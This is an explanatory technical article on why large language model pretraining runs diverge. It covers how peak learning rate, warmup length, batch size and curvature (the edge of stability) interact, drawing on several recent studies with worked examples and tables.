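# Predicting training divergence in large language models from peak learning rate, warmup steps and model size

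## Learning-rate schedules and what counts as a diverged run

A training run diverges when the network's error, which should fall as it sees more data, instead blows up or settles at a high level. For large language models, divergence is most expensive during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. A common cause is a learning rate that is too high. The learning rate is the number that scales each update to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Too high a rate makes each update overshoot, while too low a rate makes the model learn slowly.

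The peak learning rate above which training diverges depends on model size, run length, and how gradually the learning rate rises to its peak.

### Loss, steps and the optimizer

Before training starts, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain, which is about 7 for a loss of 2 and about 1,100 for a loss of 7.

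At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, backpropagation computes the gradient (how the loss would change with each weight), and an optimizer updates the weights. The amount of text per step varies widely between studies. *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models* (Xie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes formulas called Opt-Laws that predict a run's final loss, and whether it will diverge, before it starts. Its main experiments use batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens a step. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026), a study of how long warmup should last, uses 512 sequences of 256 tokens, or 131,072 tokens a step. A 1,000-step warmup therefore covers 32 times as much text in the first study as in the second. Differences like this may explain why some papers seem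 to disagree about warmup.

The usual optimizer is AdamW. When Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a practical guide to training language models, surveyed the field in 2025, it listed two models trained with a newer optimizer called Muon and put "everyone else" under AdamW. Plain gradient descent would subtract η·g from each weight w, where η is the learning rate and g the gradient for that weight. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

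m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ·w )

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older values fade from the averages; Topollai and Choromanska use 0.9 and 0.99. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero.

AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so a step can be too large even when the gradients are small. At the first step, the bias-corrected averages are g and g², so the result of the division is +1 or −1 and, ignoring weight decay, every weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. Later, noisy gradients partly cancel in the numerator and the moves shrink, but η still sets their scale.

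Most recipes add gradient clipping. If the length of the whole gradient vector, ‖g‖, exceeds a limit c, the training code multiplies the gradient by c/‖g‖, which reduces its length to c without changing its direction. Clipping keeps a single batch with an unusually large gradient from dominating AdamW's running averages. It does not cap the learning rate, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor hardly changes the ratio AdamW uses to set its step. Xie and colleagues set c to 1.0, as did Topollai and Choromanska, and runs in both studies still failed.

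### The schedule

A schedule fixes the learning rate for every step of the run. Almost all schedules for language models open with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs in a straight line from near zero to its peak, η_max. After that it either starts to decay at once or holds at the peak for a while first. For a run of S steps with a warmup steps and a linear decay, the simplest case in Xie and colleagues' experiments, the formula is:

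η(t) = η_max · t / a, for t up to a

η(t) = η_max · (S − t) / (S − a), from then on

In one of the larger runs, a model with about 4 billion weights trains on 300 billion tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a warmup of 500 steps. At 4.2 million tokens a step, the run takes about 71,500 steps.

| Step | Phase | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | warmup | 0.000002 |
| 250 | warmup | 0.0005 |
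| 500 | peak | 0.001 |
| 36,000 | decay | 0.0005 |
| 71,500 | end | 0 |

Warmup takes up 0.7% of the steps here, a quantity called the warmup fraction. The run finished at a loss of 1.985.

Other schedules differ mainly in how long they stay near the peak. Cosine decay follows half a cosine wave instead of a straight line, so the rate stays near the peak for longer before it drops. A warmup–stable–decay schedule holds the peak for most of the run and decays only at the end. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small open model for European languages, reports a variant in which the learning rate rose to 0.0025 over 6,000 steps and stayed there for 40,000, after which the team manually cut it to 0.0005 because progress was slowing. The rate then fell linearly to zero over the last tenth of the 715,000 steps. The runs in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, held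 the peak rate from the end of warmup to the last step, except for the smallest model, which used cosine decay.

According to Hugging Face, most modern models use a fixed number of warmup steps, such as 2,000, regardless of model size or run length. Only very short runs set warmup as a percentage of the run's length, typically 1–5%.

### Four ways for a run to go wrong

The mildest form of instability is a loss spike that recovers, meaning the training loss jumps and then returns to its earlier path. *MiniLingua* reports several gradient spikes and judges them benign because training recovered quickly each time. *K2-Horizon* flags a spike wherever a z-score for the loss exceeds 5. A spike can do harm even if the loss recovers. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the training of the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and have little effect, from wide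 ones, which last longer and can push benchmark results down towards random guessing. Ling's training code skips the update when it detects a spike, mixes the data from the skipped step back into later batches, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists, so some recoveries involve intervention.

Other spikes never come back down. In *Spike No More* (2023), the loss of a model with a standard setup spiked several times early in training, then exploded at about step 13,000. Hugging Face tried peak learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05 on a model with a billion weights, and at 0.05 the loss spiked almost immediately and never recovered. In a production run, engineers tend to go back to a copy of the model saved before the spike and continue from there, so nobody may ever learn whether the loss would have recovered. *K2-Horizon* therefore treats spikes on these abandoned branches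 only as candidate failures.

A plateau at high loss is harder to notice because every number stays finite and nothing crashes. The run can complete all its steps while its loss stays nearly flat, far above that of a working model. Xie and colleagues give 7 as the typical loss and plot every failed run at 7.

Numerical overflow occurs when a value exceeds the largest number its format can represent. In the 16-bit format float16 that limit is 65,504, so even e¹² is out of range. The format bfloat16, which Topollai and Choromanska use, reaches about 10³⁸ but has fewer digits of precision. A value beyond the limit becomes "infinity", and operations such as infinity minus infinity yield "not a number", or NaN. Once a NaN gets into the weights, it spreads to nearly everything the model computes, and the run is over unless someone restores an earlier copy. An overflow can be the last stage of a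 spike, but a software fault can also cause one at a sensible learning rate. When runs are labeled automatically, a loss threshold alone misses those whose loss is NaN, because the comparison "NaN > 6" returns false.

Google's tuning guide for deep learning distinguishes instability at the start of training from sudden instability in the middle, and adds that any training setup becomes unstable if the learning rate is high enough. A run that is stable through warmup can therefore still become unstable later.

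### What a loss of 7 means

A run whose loss plateaus at 7 has learned something. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, roughly the size that Topollai and Choromanska use, would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, which is more than three nats higher.

The better comparison is with a model that predicts tokens from their overall frequencies and ignores context. The lowest loss such a model can reach is the Shannon entropy of the token frequencies, −Σ p·ln p, where p is each token's share of the text (Kim, 2025, *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*). Kim's figures allow a rough estimate for English web text. With a vocabulary of about 49,000, a code based on token frequencies alone would compress a corpus of 45.97 billion bytes to 10.43 billion. If the corpus contains 10 billion tokens, the count Kim gives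 for the similar GPT-2 tokenizer, the entropy is 8.3 bits, or 5.8 nats, per token. Kim's training setup implies somewhat longer tokens (7.5 billion for 40 billion characters), which would raise the estimate to 6.7 nats. Working models in the same study, which use context, reach about 3.2 nats.

So a plateau of 7 lies close to the frequency-only level, perhaps a little above it. This suggests that a diverged model still puts high probability on "the" and on commas but has lost, or never acquired, any use of the preceding words. Two other findings make this plausible. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that the predictions of all four models it studied moved towards the token frequencies early in training and only then away from them. A model can also get stuck at this stage. In *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024), a transformer (the standard architecture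 for language models) trained on artificial character sequences never improved on the best frequency-only model, whatever its depth, width or number of attention heads.

Neither of those papers studied runs that failed because of a high learning rate, though, and Xie and colleagues used a different corpus from Kim's. Someone could easily settle the matter by comparing a failed run's predictions directly with the token frequencies.

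### Where to draw the line

Predicting divergence requires choosing a rule for labeling past runs as diverged or successful. Xie and colleagues call a run divergent if its final loss exceeds 6, and 26 of the 260 runs in their main grid met that criterion. The pretraining losses they tabulate for successful runs lie between 1.985 and 3.205, while failed runs end near 7, so lowering the threshold to 5 would probably change few labels.

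However, this threshold does not suit every setting. A model that reads raw bytes has a vocabulary of 256, so uniform guessing gives a loss of only 5.5 nats, and the model could learn nothing and still count as convergent. The rule also depends only on the loss at the end of the run. A model whose loss plateaued for a third of training and then fell to 3 by the end gets the same label as one that trained smoothly. Similarly, a wide loss spike does not affect the label if the loss has come down again by the last step.

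Topollai and Choromanska count a run as successful if it completes and converges. To find the shortest warmup that works at a given peak learning rate, they take the smallest tested value with at least one successful run, so a setting that fails once and works once counts as workable. This rule is reasonable for mapping what is possible, but it is lenient for anyone who will get only one attempt.

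How the studies label failed runs also affects their predictions of the final loss, because both drop those runs before fitting their final-loss formulas. Xie and colleagues would count a run that ended at a loss of 5.9 as a success and keep it in their data.

### Why the choice comes before the run

Predicting divergence matters because engineers usually cannot try a learning rate on a large model and start again if it fails. Xie and colleagues describe such training as "typically a one-off endeavor", for which the team must choose the peak learning rate, warmup and schedule in advance. Hugging Face likewise says it would be impractical to repeat a training run of several weeks just to compare learning rates.

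Short trial runs can rule out poor learning rates but may not identify the best one. In the four-rate sweep, 0.05 diverged and 0.0001 was slow, but 0.0005 and 0.005 gave about equal results despite a tenfold difference. Hugging Face also warns that the rate that converges fastest in a short trial may not be best for the full run.

The SmolLM3 team chose a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for its model, which has 3 billion weights. In trials on 100 billion tokens, 0.0002 converged much faster than 0.0001, and 0.0003 did slightly better still. The team judged that this small gain did not justify the greater risk of instability over a long run. Without a full-length run at 0.0003, we can't tell whether that rate would have been unstable.

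## When a step is too large for the curvature of the loss

A full-length trial run is the surest way to find the highest safe learning rate, but it also takes the most compute. Calculating the rate seems to take less, because optimization theory gives a formula for the largest step that gradient descent can take without overshooting. The formula depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights change.

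### One weight

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w and has the shape of a parabola, L(w) = ½·h·w². The minimum is at zero, so w is also the error. The slope at w is h·w, and the constant h is the curvature. Gradient descent subtracts η times the slope:

w ← w − η·h·w = (1 − ηh)·w

Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. The error shrinks as long as this factor is between −1 and 1, which means ηh is between 0 and 2. Once ηh exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. The stability threshold for the learning rate is therefore 2/h.

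With h = 100, the threshold is 0.02. Starting from an error of 1, three learning rates give these results:

| Learning rate | Factor per step | Error after 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 2.6 | 117 |

At a learning rate of 0.005, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. At 0.019 it jumps back and forth across the minimum but still converges, because each jump is a tenth smaller than the last. At 0.021, about 10% higher, each jump is a tenth larger than the last, and after 50 steps the loss has grown from 50 to about 690,000.

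### Many weights, and AdamW

When a model has many weights, the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. A quadratic loss behaves like a separate parabola along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and the corresponding eigenvalue is that parabola's curvature. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Gradient descent is stable only if it is stable in every direction, so η must stay below 2 divided by the sharpness.

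*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss whose curvature is 20 in a sharp direction and 1 in a flat one, which puts the learning rate threshold at 0.1. A learning rate of 0.09 converges in both directions. At 0.11, the error in the flat direction still shrinks by 11% a step, but the error in the sharp direction grows by 20% a step, so the run diverges.

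One way AdamW changes the calculation is by dividing each weight's update by √v̂. A weight with a small √v̂ therefore takes larger steps, which affects stability in the same way as a larger curvature. Stability then depends on the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2)·H·P^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian and P is a diagonal matrix containing √v̂ + ε for each weight. For a single weight with curvature h, this reduces to h/(√v̂ + ε), so a curvature of 100 with a √v̂ of 0.01 counts as about 10,000.

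Second, AdamW steps along a running average of gradients. Near the threshold the error changes sign at every step, and so does the gradient, so the average mostly cancels. For gradients that alternate between +g and −g, the average settles at a size of g·(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), which is g/19 at the usual β₁ of 0.9. Steps 19 times smaller allow a threshold 19 times higher:

η · (preconditioned sharpness) < 2·(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 38

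At a learning rate of 0.001, the preconditioned sharpness can therefore reach 38,000 before the quadratic model predicts growing oscillation. Weight decay barely matters here. According to Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, a weight decay of λ replaces 2/η with 2/η − λ, so a decay of 0.1 changes 2,000 to 1,999.9.

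This derivation assumes that P stays fixed, but AdamW updates it at every step. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters by comparing Adam with "frozen Adam", which keeps the preconditioner from one moment in training. Adam became unstable at the same threshold as frozen Adam. They found the corresponding threshold for seven other adaptive optimizers, including AdamW, when training a small image classifier on the full dataset at every step.

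### Crossing the threshold without diverging

Neural networks routinely cross the threshold and keep learning, although the quadratic model predicts that a run will fail soon after crossing it. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness rose while training was stable, a tendency that Cohen and colleagues named progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, it eventually reached 2/0.01 = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, with growing swings, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked before coming down again. For the rest of training, in a regime called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss went up and down over short stretches while falling over long ones.

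The quadratic model misses the recovery because it keeps the curvature constant. In a real network the curvature changes as the weights move, and a toy loss with two weights shows how this can rescue a run. Let L(x, y) = ½·y·x², so that the weight y is the curvature along x. Gradient descent makes two updates at each step:

x ← (1 − ηy)·x

y ← y − ½·η·x²

A learning rate of η = 0.02 is stable for curvatures up to 100. Suppose training starts slightly above that limit, at y = 105 and x = 0.1. At first x grows by 10% per step, as in the table above, and the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 2,800 over about 50 steps. As x grows, the second update reduces y by more at each step. Once y falls below 100, x starts to shrink, and y settles near 94, where this learning rate is stable.

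If y starts at 150 instead, x doubles at each step. The correction then comes too late and is too large. After 12 steps, y has overshot to about −113, and x grows without limit. In this toy example, a curvature 5% above the threshold causes a loss spike that recovers, and a curvature 50% above it causes divergence.

*Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) describes the same two outcomes in real networks. When the learning rate is above the stability threshold but below a second, higher limit, the loss rises, the sharpness drops, and training becomes stable again. Above the second limit, the sharpness does not fall in time. The loss can then go to infinity under plain stochastic gradient descent, while under Adam it may improve little on its starting value, much like the high plateaus in Xie and colleagues' failed runs. Adam's normalized steps probably explain the difference,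 since they keep the weights from growing as quickly.

Adam can also recover by adapting its preconditioner, which makes it more tolerant of sharp regions than plain gradient descent. In the 2022 experiments, an instability at a low learning rate produced large gradients, which raised v̂ and so lowered the preconditioned sharpness, while the raw sharpness kept rising. At a higher learning rate, both the preconditioned and raw sharpness fell because the weights moved to a flatter region. Adapting the preconditioner does not guarantee recovery, however. Cohen and colleagues also trained two transformer translation models with the same learning rate of 0.001 and 40,000-step warmup. In both, the preconditioned sharpness closely tracked 38/η as the learning rate rose. The model that applied layer normalization before each block trained successfully, but the one that applied it after each block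 failed late in the warmup.

### Measuring the edge in language models

These early experiments used small networks, because finding the top eigenvalue of a Hessian can take hundreds of passes through the model. Kalra and colleagues avoid the Hessian by searching along the optimizer's current update for the smallest learning rate that would raise the loss, which takes five or six forward passes. They call two divided by that rate the "critical sharpness". They measured it on saved copies of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, and found that progressive sharpening continues at that scale. In smaller models trained with AdamW, they compared critical sharpness with the preconditioned sharpness, which fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again during decay.

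The most detailed measurements come from Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, who had an earlier version out by July and revised it in October. They looked for the threshold by simulation, because differences between batches can move it away from the value that the sharpness alone predicts. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, together with AdamW's running averages.
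2. For each new batch, replace the true loss with the quadratic that has the same value, gradient and Hessian at the checkpoint.
3. Freeze the preconditioner and run AdamW on these quadratics for 50 steps, or 25 for the larger models.
4. Repeat the simulation with the same batches at several multiples of the learning rate that the real run was using, such as 0.6 to 1.4.
5. Find the smallest multiple at which the weights explode, meaning that their distance from the checkpoint reaches 100,000.

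They count a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if the smallest multiple of the training learning rate that makes the simulation explode is between 0.9 and 1.1. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate and exploded at 1.2 times.

Without a correction, this simulation explodes at every learning rate, because the Hessian of a language model also has negative eigenvalues. The loss curves downwards along those directions, and the factor 1 − ηh becomes 1 + η|h|, which is above 1 for any positive η. A lower learning rate only slows the growth. Cai and colleagues call this state the "edge of convexity" when the magnitude of the most negative curvature is at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature. To isolate the instability that depends on the learning rate, they add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, just strongly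 enough to cancel the estimated negative curvature. At a checkpoint where they ran the simulation both with and without the penalty, a sharp boundary between stable and exploding learning rates appeared only with the penalty.

The study covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs of GPT-style models with 43 million, 104 million, 344 million and 787 million weights. Training was at the edge at many of the checkpoints, and the edge of convexity appeared throughout, though it weakened as the learning rate decayed.

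The setup leaves out the instability that rare tokens can cause. The weights specific to a rare token have a √v̂ close to zero, so their preconditioned curvature can be enormous when the token appears. Cai and colleagues used a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and removed sequences with rare tokens from the data for the simulations. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) had to do something similar in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, because nearly every setting in their simulations exploded after a single spike until they filtered out the most extreme 1% of sequences. Real AdamW reduces this problem by updating v̂ with the new gradient before it takes the step, so the simulations may exaggerate it.

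### Batch size

Small batches can lower the threshold, because curvature varies between batches. For example, a weight's curvature might average 100 but be 0 on half the batches and 200 on the other half. At a learning rate of 0.015, which is safe for a constant curvature of 100, the error stays the same on half the steps and doubles in size on the other half, so it explodes. The threshold is 0.01, half of what it would be for a constant curvature of 100. Larger batches average out these differences and bring the threshold back towards 0.02.

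Cai and colleagues found the edge only above a certain batch size, so smaller batches do not necessarily bring a run closer to instability. When they trained the 43-million-weight model with 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch, it stayed near the edge for most of training. With 256 sequences, none of the multiples they tested made training explode from step 3,600 onwards. Across five datasets, the edge tended to appear at a larger batch size when the model could use larger batches without a worse final loss (a correlation of 0.95).

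Meterez and colleagues dispute part of this. They trained a 150-million-weight model on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and concluded that most of training happened within a factor of two of the edge at all three batch sizes. With small batches, the limit was set by noise, which depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, while with large batches it was the usual one set by the average curvature.

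They attribute the disagreement to the length of the simulations. Fifty steps cover very little text when the batch is small, so a slow, noise-driven explosion may not have time to appear. Their own simulations ran for a tenth of the training tokens, about 290 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch and about 4,600 with 64. They were responding to an earlier version of Cai and colleagues' paper, but the October version also uses 25 or 50 steps, so the objection still applies. The failure to find an edge at small batch sizes is therefore weak evidence that small-batch runs are far from instability. The finding at large batch sizes is firmer because both groups agree on it.

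Xie and colleagues' runs probably belong to the large-batch regime. They used 4.2 million tokens per step, eight times as many as in the 512-sequence batches with which Cai and colleagues' smallest model trained at the edge of stability. Topollai and Choromanska used 131,072 tokens per step, half as many as in the batches with which that model no longer trained at the edge, so noise may have played a larger part in their failed runs.

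### Raising the peak rate past the edge

Cai and colleagues also trained three models at eight peak learning rates, doubling from 0.0003125 to 0.04. Each run used 20 tokens per weight. The learning rate warmed up over the first 4% of steps and decayed linearly over the last 20%. The researchers simulated ten checkpoints from the constant-rate phase of each run.

| Model | Weights | Sequences per batch | Highest peak rate at which training stayed near the edge | Checkpoints past the edge at higher peak rates |
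|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-small | 104 million | 512 | 0.01 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-medium | 344 million | 1,024 | 0.005 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-large | 787 million | 1,536 | 0.00125 | 44 of 50 |

Here "past the edge" means that the simulation exploded at less than 0.9 times the learning rate in use. GPT-small went past the edge at a peak learning rate between 0.01 and 0.02, and GPT-medium between 0.005 and 0.01. At a peak of 0.04, the estimated threshold averaged about a tenth of the training rate. No tested multiple of the training rate was stable at that peak for half of GPT-small's checkpoints, seven of GPT-medium's ten, and all of GPT-large's.

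Under the quadratic model, these runs should have diverged within a few dozen steps. But Cai and colleagues report that very high peak rates led to a higher final loss, and GPT-large finished training even at 0.04. Hugging Face's model of similar size diverged at 0.05. The two setups differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but Cai and colleagues had stabilized the attention layers with query and key normalization and a gating mechanism, which may have helped.

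Rejecting every learning rate that takes training past the edge can rule out the best one. GPT-large's best peak rate was 0.0025, twice the highest rate at which it stayed near the edge, and at least four of its ten checkpoints at 0.0025 were past the edge.

Larger models may well leave the edge at lower learning rates, as the table also seems to show. But they had larger batches and longer runs too (about 4,000, 6,600 and 10,000 steps), so this sweep cannot separate the effect of model size from the effects of batch size and run length.

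### Why the threshold cannot be read off at the start

Because of progressive sharpening, an engineer cannot reliably choose a peak learning rate by measuring the sharpness of a newly initialized model and staying below the resulting threshold. In one of the 2021 experiments, an image classifier started with a sharpness of about 6.3, which gives a threshold of 0.32 for plain gradient descent. When Cohen and colleagues trained it with steps small enough to remain stable throughout, the sharpness rose by a factor of about 350, to 2,227.6, which gives a threshold of 0.0009. The network trained well at a rate of 0.16, in 329 steps, whereas training at any rate low enough to avoid the edge of stability would have taken at least 16,622.

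The sharpness did not reach 2,227.6 at the higher rate, because the instability kept it lower. The learning rate therefore helps determine the threshold that is supposed to limit it. Cohen and colleagues showed this directly by cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped rising only when training was back at the edge of stability.

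Cai and colleagues saw a similar response in language models. They cut the learning rate of a 43-million-weight model to 0.6 times its peak of 0.002. If the threshold had not moved, it would have been about 1.7 times the new rate. The median after the cut was 1.3 times, so the threshold had fallen by roughly a fifth. But after a cut to 0.3 times the peak, no tested multiple of the learning rate made training explode at 35 of the 41 later checkpoints, and the model did not return to the edge. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness rises only if the sharpness at which training would settle is higher than the initial sharpness and the learning rate leaves it room to rise.

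Even a perfect measurement of the threshold during training would not show whether a run is about to fail, because the learning rate is usually close to the threshold in healthy runs with large batches. It would be more useful to know the second, higher limit, beyond which the curvature cannot fall fast enough to prevent divergence. No simple formula gives that limit, which changes during training and depends on how the loss departs from a quadratic. The stability condition ignores that departure.

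Real training also departs most from the quadratic model early on, when a forecast would have to be made. Meterez and colleagues compared the two using quadratic models built at different checkpoints. Near the end of a run, the quadratic model predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for up to the next tenth of training, but a tenth of the way through, it was that accurate for at most 0.3% of training.

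The condition is still useful because it explains why a higher learning rate needs a flatter loss, and why a model can tolerate a rate late in warmup that would have made it diverge at the first step, when the curvature may still be high. Xie and colleagues base their divergence rule on a threshold of the same form, 2/L, but fit its value to the outcomes of past runs instead of measuring the curvature of a new model.

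## How warmup raises the highest usable learning rate

A learning rate that makes a model diverge after a short warmup can work after a longer one. In *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, Popel and Bojar (2018) trained an English-to-Czech translation model on one graphics processor, using a toolkit with a default learning-rate setting of 0.20 and 16,000 warmup steps. With that warmup, settings from 0.05 to 0.25 gave nearly the same results, but at 0.30, translation quality climbed as usual, then fell almost to zero and stayed there. With 32,000 warmup steps, the model trained at 0.30 and even at 0.50. A setting of 1.0 diverged with 40,000 warmup steps but trained with 60,000.

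These figures exaggerate the effect, because in this toolkit a longer warmup also lowers the actual peak. The rate rises linearly and then decays with the inverse square root of the step number, so the peak is proportional to the learning rate setting divided by the square root of the warmup steps. The third column below gives the setting that would produce the same peak with a 16,000-step warmup.

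| Setting | Warmup steps | Equivalent setting at 16,000 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12,000 | 0.23 | diverged |
| 0.25 | 16,000 | 0.25 | trained |
| 0.30 | 16,000 | 0.30 | diverged |
| 0.30 | 32,000 | 0.21 | trained |
| 0.50 | 32,000 | 0.35 | trained |
| 1.0 | 40,000 | 0.63 | diverged |
| 1.0 | 60,000 | 0.52 | trained |

The successful run at 0.30 doesn't show that a longer warmup helps, because its true peak also worked with the shorter warmup. The run at 0.50 is better evidence, because its peak was 18% higher than the one that diverged with a 16,000-step warmup. The run with a 12,000-step warmup also supports the effect, since it diverged at a lower peak than a run that trained successfully with 16,000 steps. However, these seem to be single runs, and the setup was close to a sharp boundary between stable and unstable training. In a related experiment with the same model,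 cutting the batch from 1,450 tokens to 1,400 made translation quality drop after two hours.

The longer warmup did little lasting harm. With a setting of 1.0 and 60,000 warmup steps, the model was about 3 points behind the default on BLEU, a 100-point score for translation quality, after eight hours, but it had caught up after three or four days.

### Spikes after a 16-step warmup

Language models show the same dependence on warmup. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports training models with 93 million and 170 million weights using AdamW and 7.8 million tokens per step. The warmup was cut to 16 steps, and the learning rate was then held constant at one of five peaks, each double the last, from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁻⁷ (about 0.008). In every run, the loss stopped falling around the end of the warmup, and higher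 peak rates produced higher loss spikes. These problems occurred only at the start of training, so Xie and colleagues' rule would probably count the runs as successes.

Their explanation is that the loss is sharpest early in training. They measured the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in runs with a peak of 2⁻¹⁰. Sharpness was very low in the untrained model, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply. With a 16-step warmup, the learning rate reaches its peak while the sharpness is still high, so it exceeds the stability threshold. A longer warmup gives the sharpness time to fall before the learning rate peaks.

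Zhou and colleagues also offer a reason why the loss stalls near the threshold, as well as spiking above it. For gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner, they prove this bound on the change in loss over one step:

new loss − old loss ≤ −η · (1 − ½·η·Λ) · G

Here Λ is an upper limit on the preconditioned curvature along the step, and G is the sum of each weight's squared gradient times its preconditioning factor. G is positive unless the gradient is zero, so the sign of the bound depends on the bracket. If η·Λ is 1, the bracket is 0.5, and the step is guaranteed at least half the improvement that the slope alone would predict. At 1.9 the guaranteed share is 5%, and at 2 it is zero.

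The bound limits only the guaranteed improvement. Most directions are much flatter than the sharpest one, and the loss can keep falling along them, which is how healthy runs make progress for thousands of steps at the edge of stability. A plateau in the loss therefore requires something more, such as a gradient that lies mostly along the sharpest directions. That is plausible just after initialization, but Zhou and colleagues' theorem does not prove it. They also measured the raw Hessian, while the theorem concerns the preconditioned one, which can behave differently under AdamW.

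They then varied the warmup to find the length that gave the lowest validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. For peaks from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, the best length grew in proportion to the peak, reaching 1,024 steps at 2⁻⁸. The learning rate therefore climbed by about 0.000004 per step in each of these warmups. In the 16-step warmups, it climbed between 8 and 128 times as fast. The proportionality broke down at 2⁻⁷, where the best warmup was still 1,024 steps, so extrapolating it to higher peaks is unsafe.

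The figure of 1,024 warmup steps is also specific to this batch size. Each step processes 60 times as many tokens as in Topollai and Choromanska's main experiments, so 1,024 steps cover about 8 billion tokens. At the smaller batch size, that would take about 61,000 steps.

### Sharpness that falls and then rises

Zhou and colleagues present the falling sharpness as contrary to progressive sharpening, the rise that Cohen and colleagues found in small networks. The two findings fit together if sharpness falls first and rises later. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, prove that this happens in a network with only two weights, u and v, which multiplies its input by both. With an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is (1 − uv)². If the two weights start equal and close to zero, and training takes very small steps, the sharpness is 2 − 2uv until uv reaches one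 half and 6uv − 2 after that:

| uv | Loss | Sharpness | Stability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

The highest stable learning rate doubles while the loss falls from 1 to 0.25, then drops to half its starting value. An estimate of this limit based on the curvature at the start would therefore also be too low shortly afterwards.

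Alimisis and colleagues saw the same sequence in a language model with 70 million weights, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and gradient clipping. The estimated curvature fell, then rose, then settled at the edge of stability. The falling phase accounted for about 20% of the total reduction in loss. The curvature began to rise at the same loss value for each learning rate and both ways of initializing the weights, which suggests that the turning point depends on how much the model has learned rather than on the number of training steps.

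According to Kalra and Barkeshli, sharpness can fall or rise at the start of a run, depending on the initialization and on how the network's weights are parameterized. That would explain why Cohen and colleagues' image classifier became sharper from the start.

A learning rate above the threshold can also force the sharpness down. Zhou and colleagues' sharpness curves come from runs with a 16-step warmup, so they may show this forced drop as well as a natural one. Alimisis and colleagues' models provide cleaner evidence for the natural drop, because the estimated curvature of models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights fell roughly in line with the loss even at a constant rate of only 0.0001.

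If sharpness falls by itself, warmup can raise the learning rate slowly enough that it never crosses the stability threshold. If instability forces sharpness down, warmup keeps the learning rate from going far past the threshold at each crossing, so the loss is more likely to spike and recover than to diverge.

### The shortest warmup that works

Topollai and Choromanska directly measured how much warmup different peak learning rates require. They trained models with about 60, 100 and 350 million weights at up to 12 peak learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.008. Each run lasted 128,000 steps, with a warmup of 0 to 64,000 steps, after which the learning rate stayed at its peak. For each model size and peak rate, they recorded the shortest warmup that had at least one successful run.

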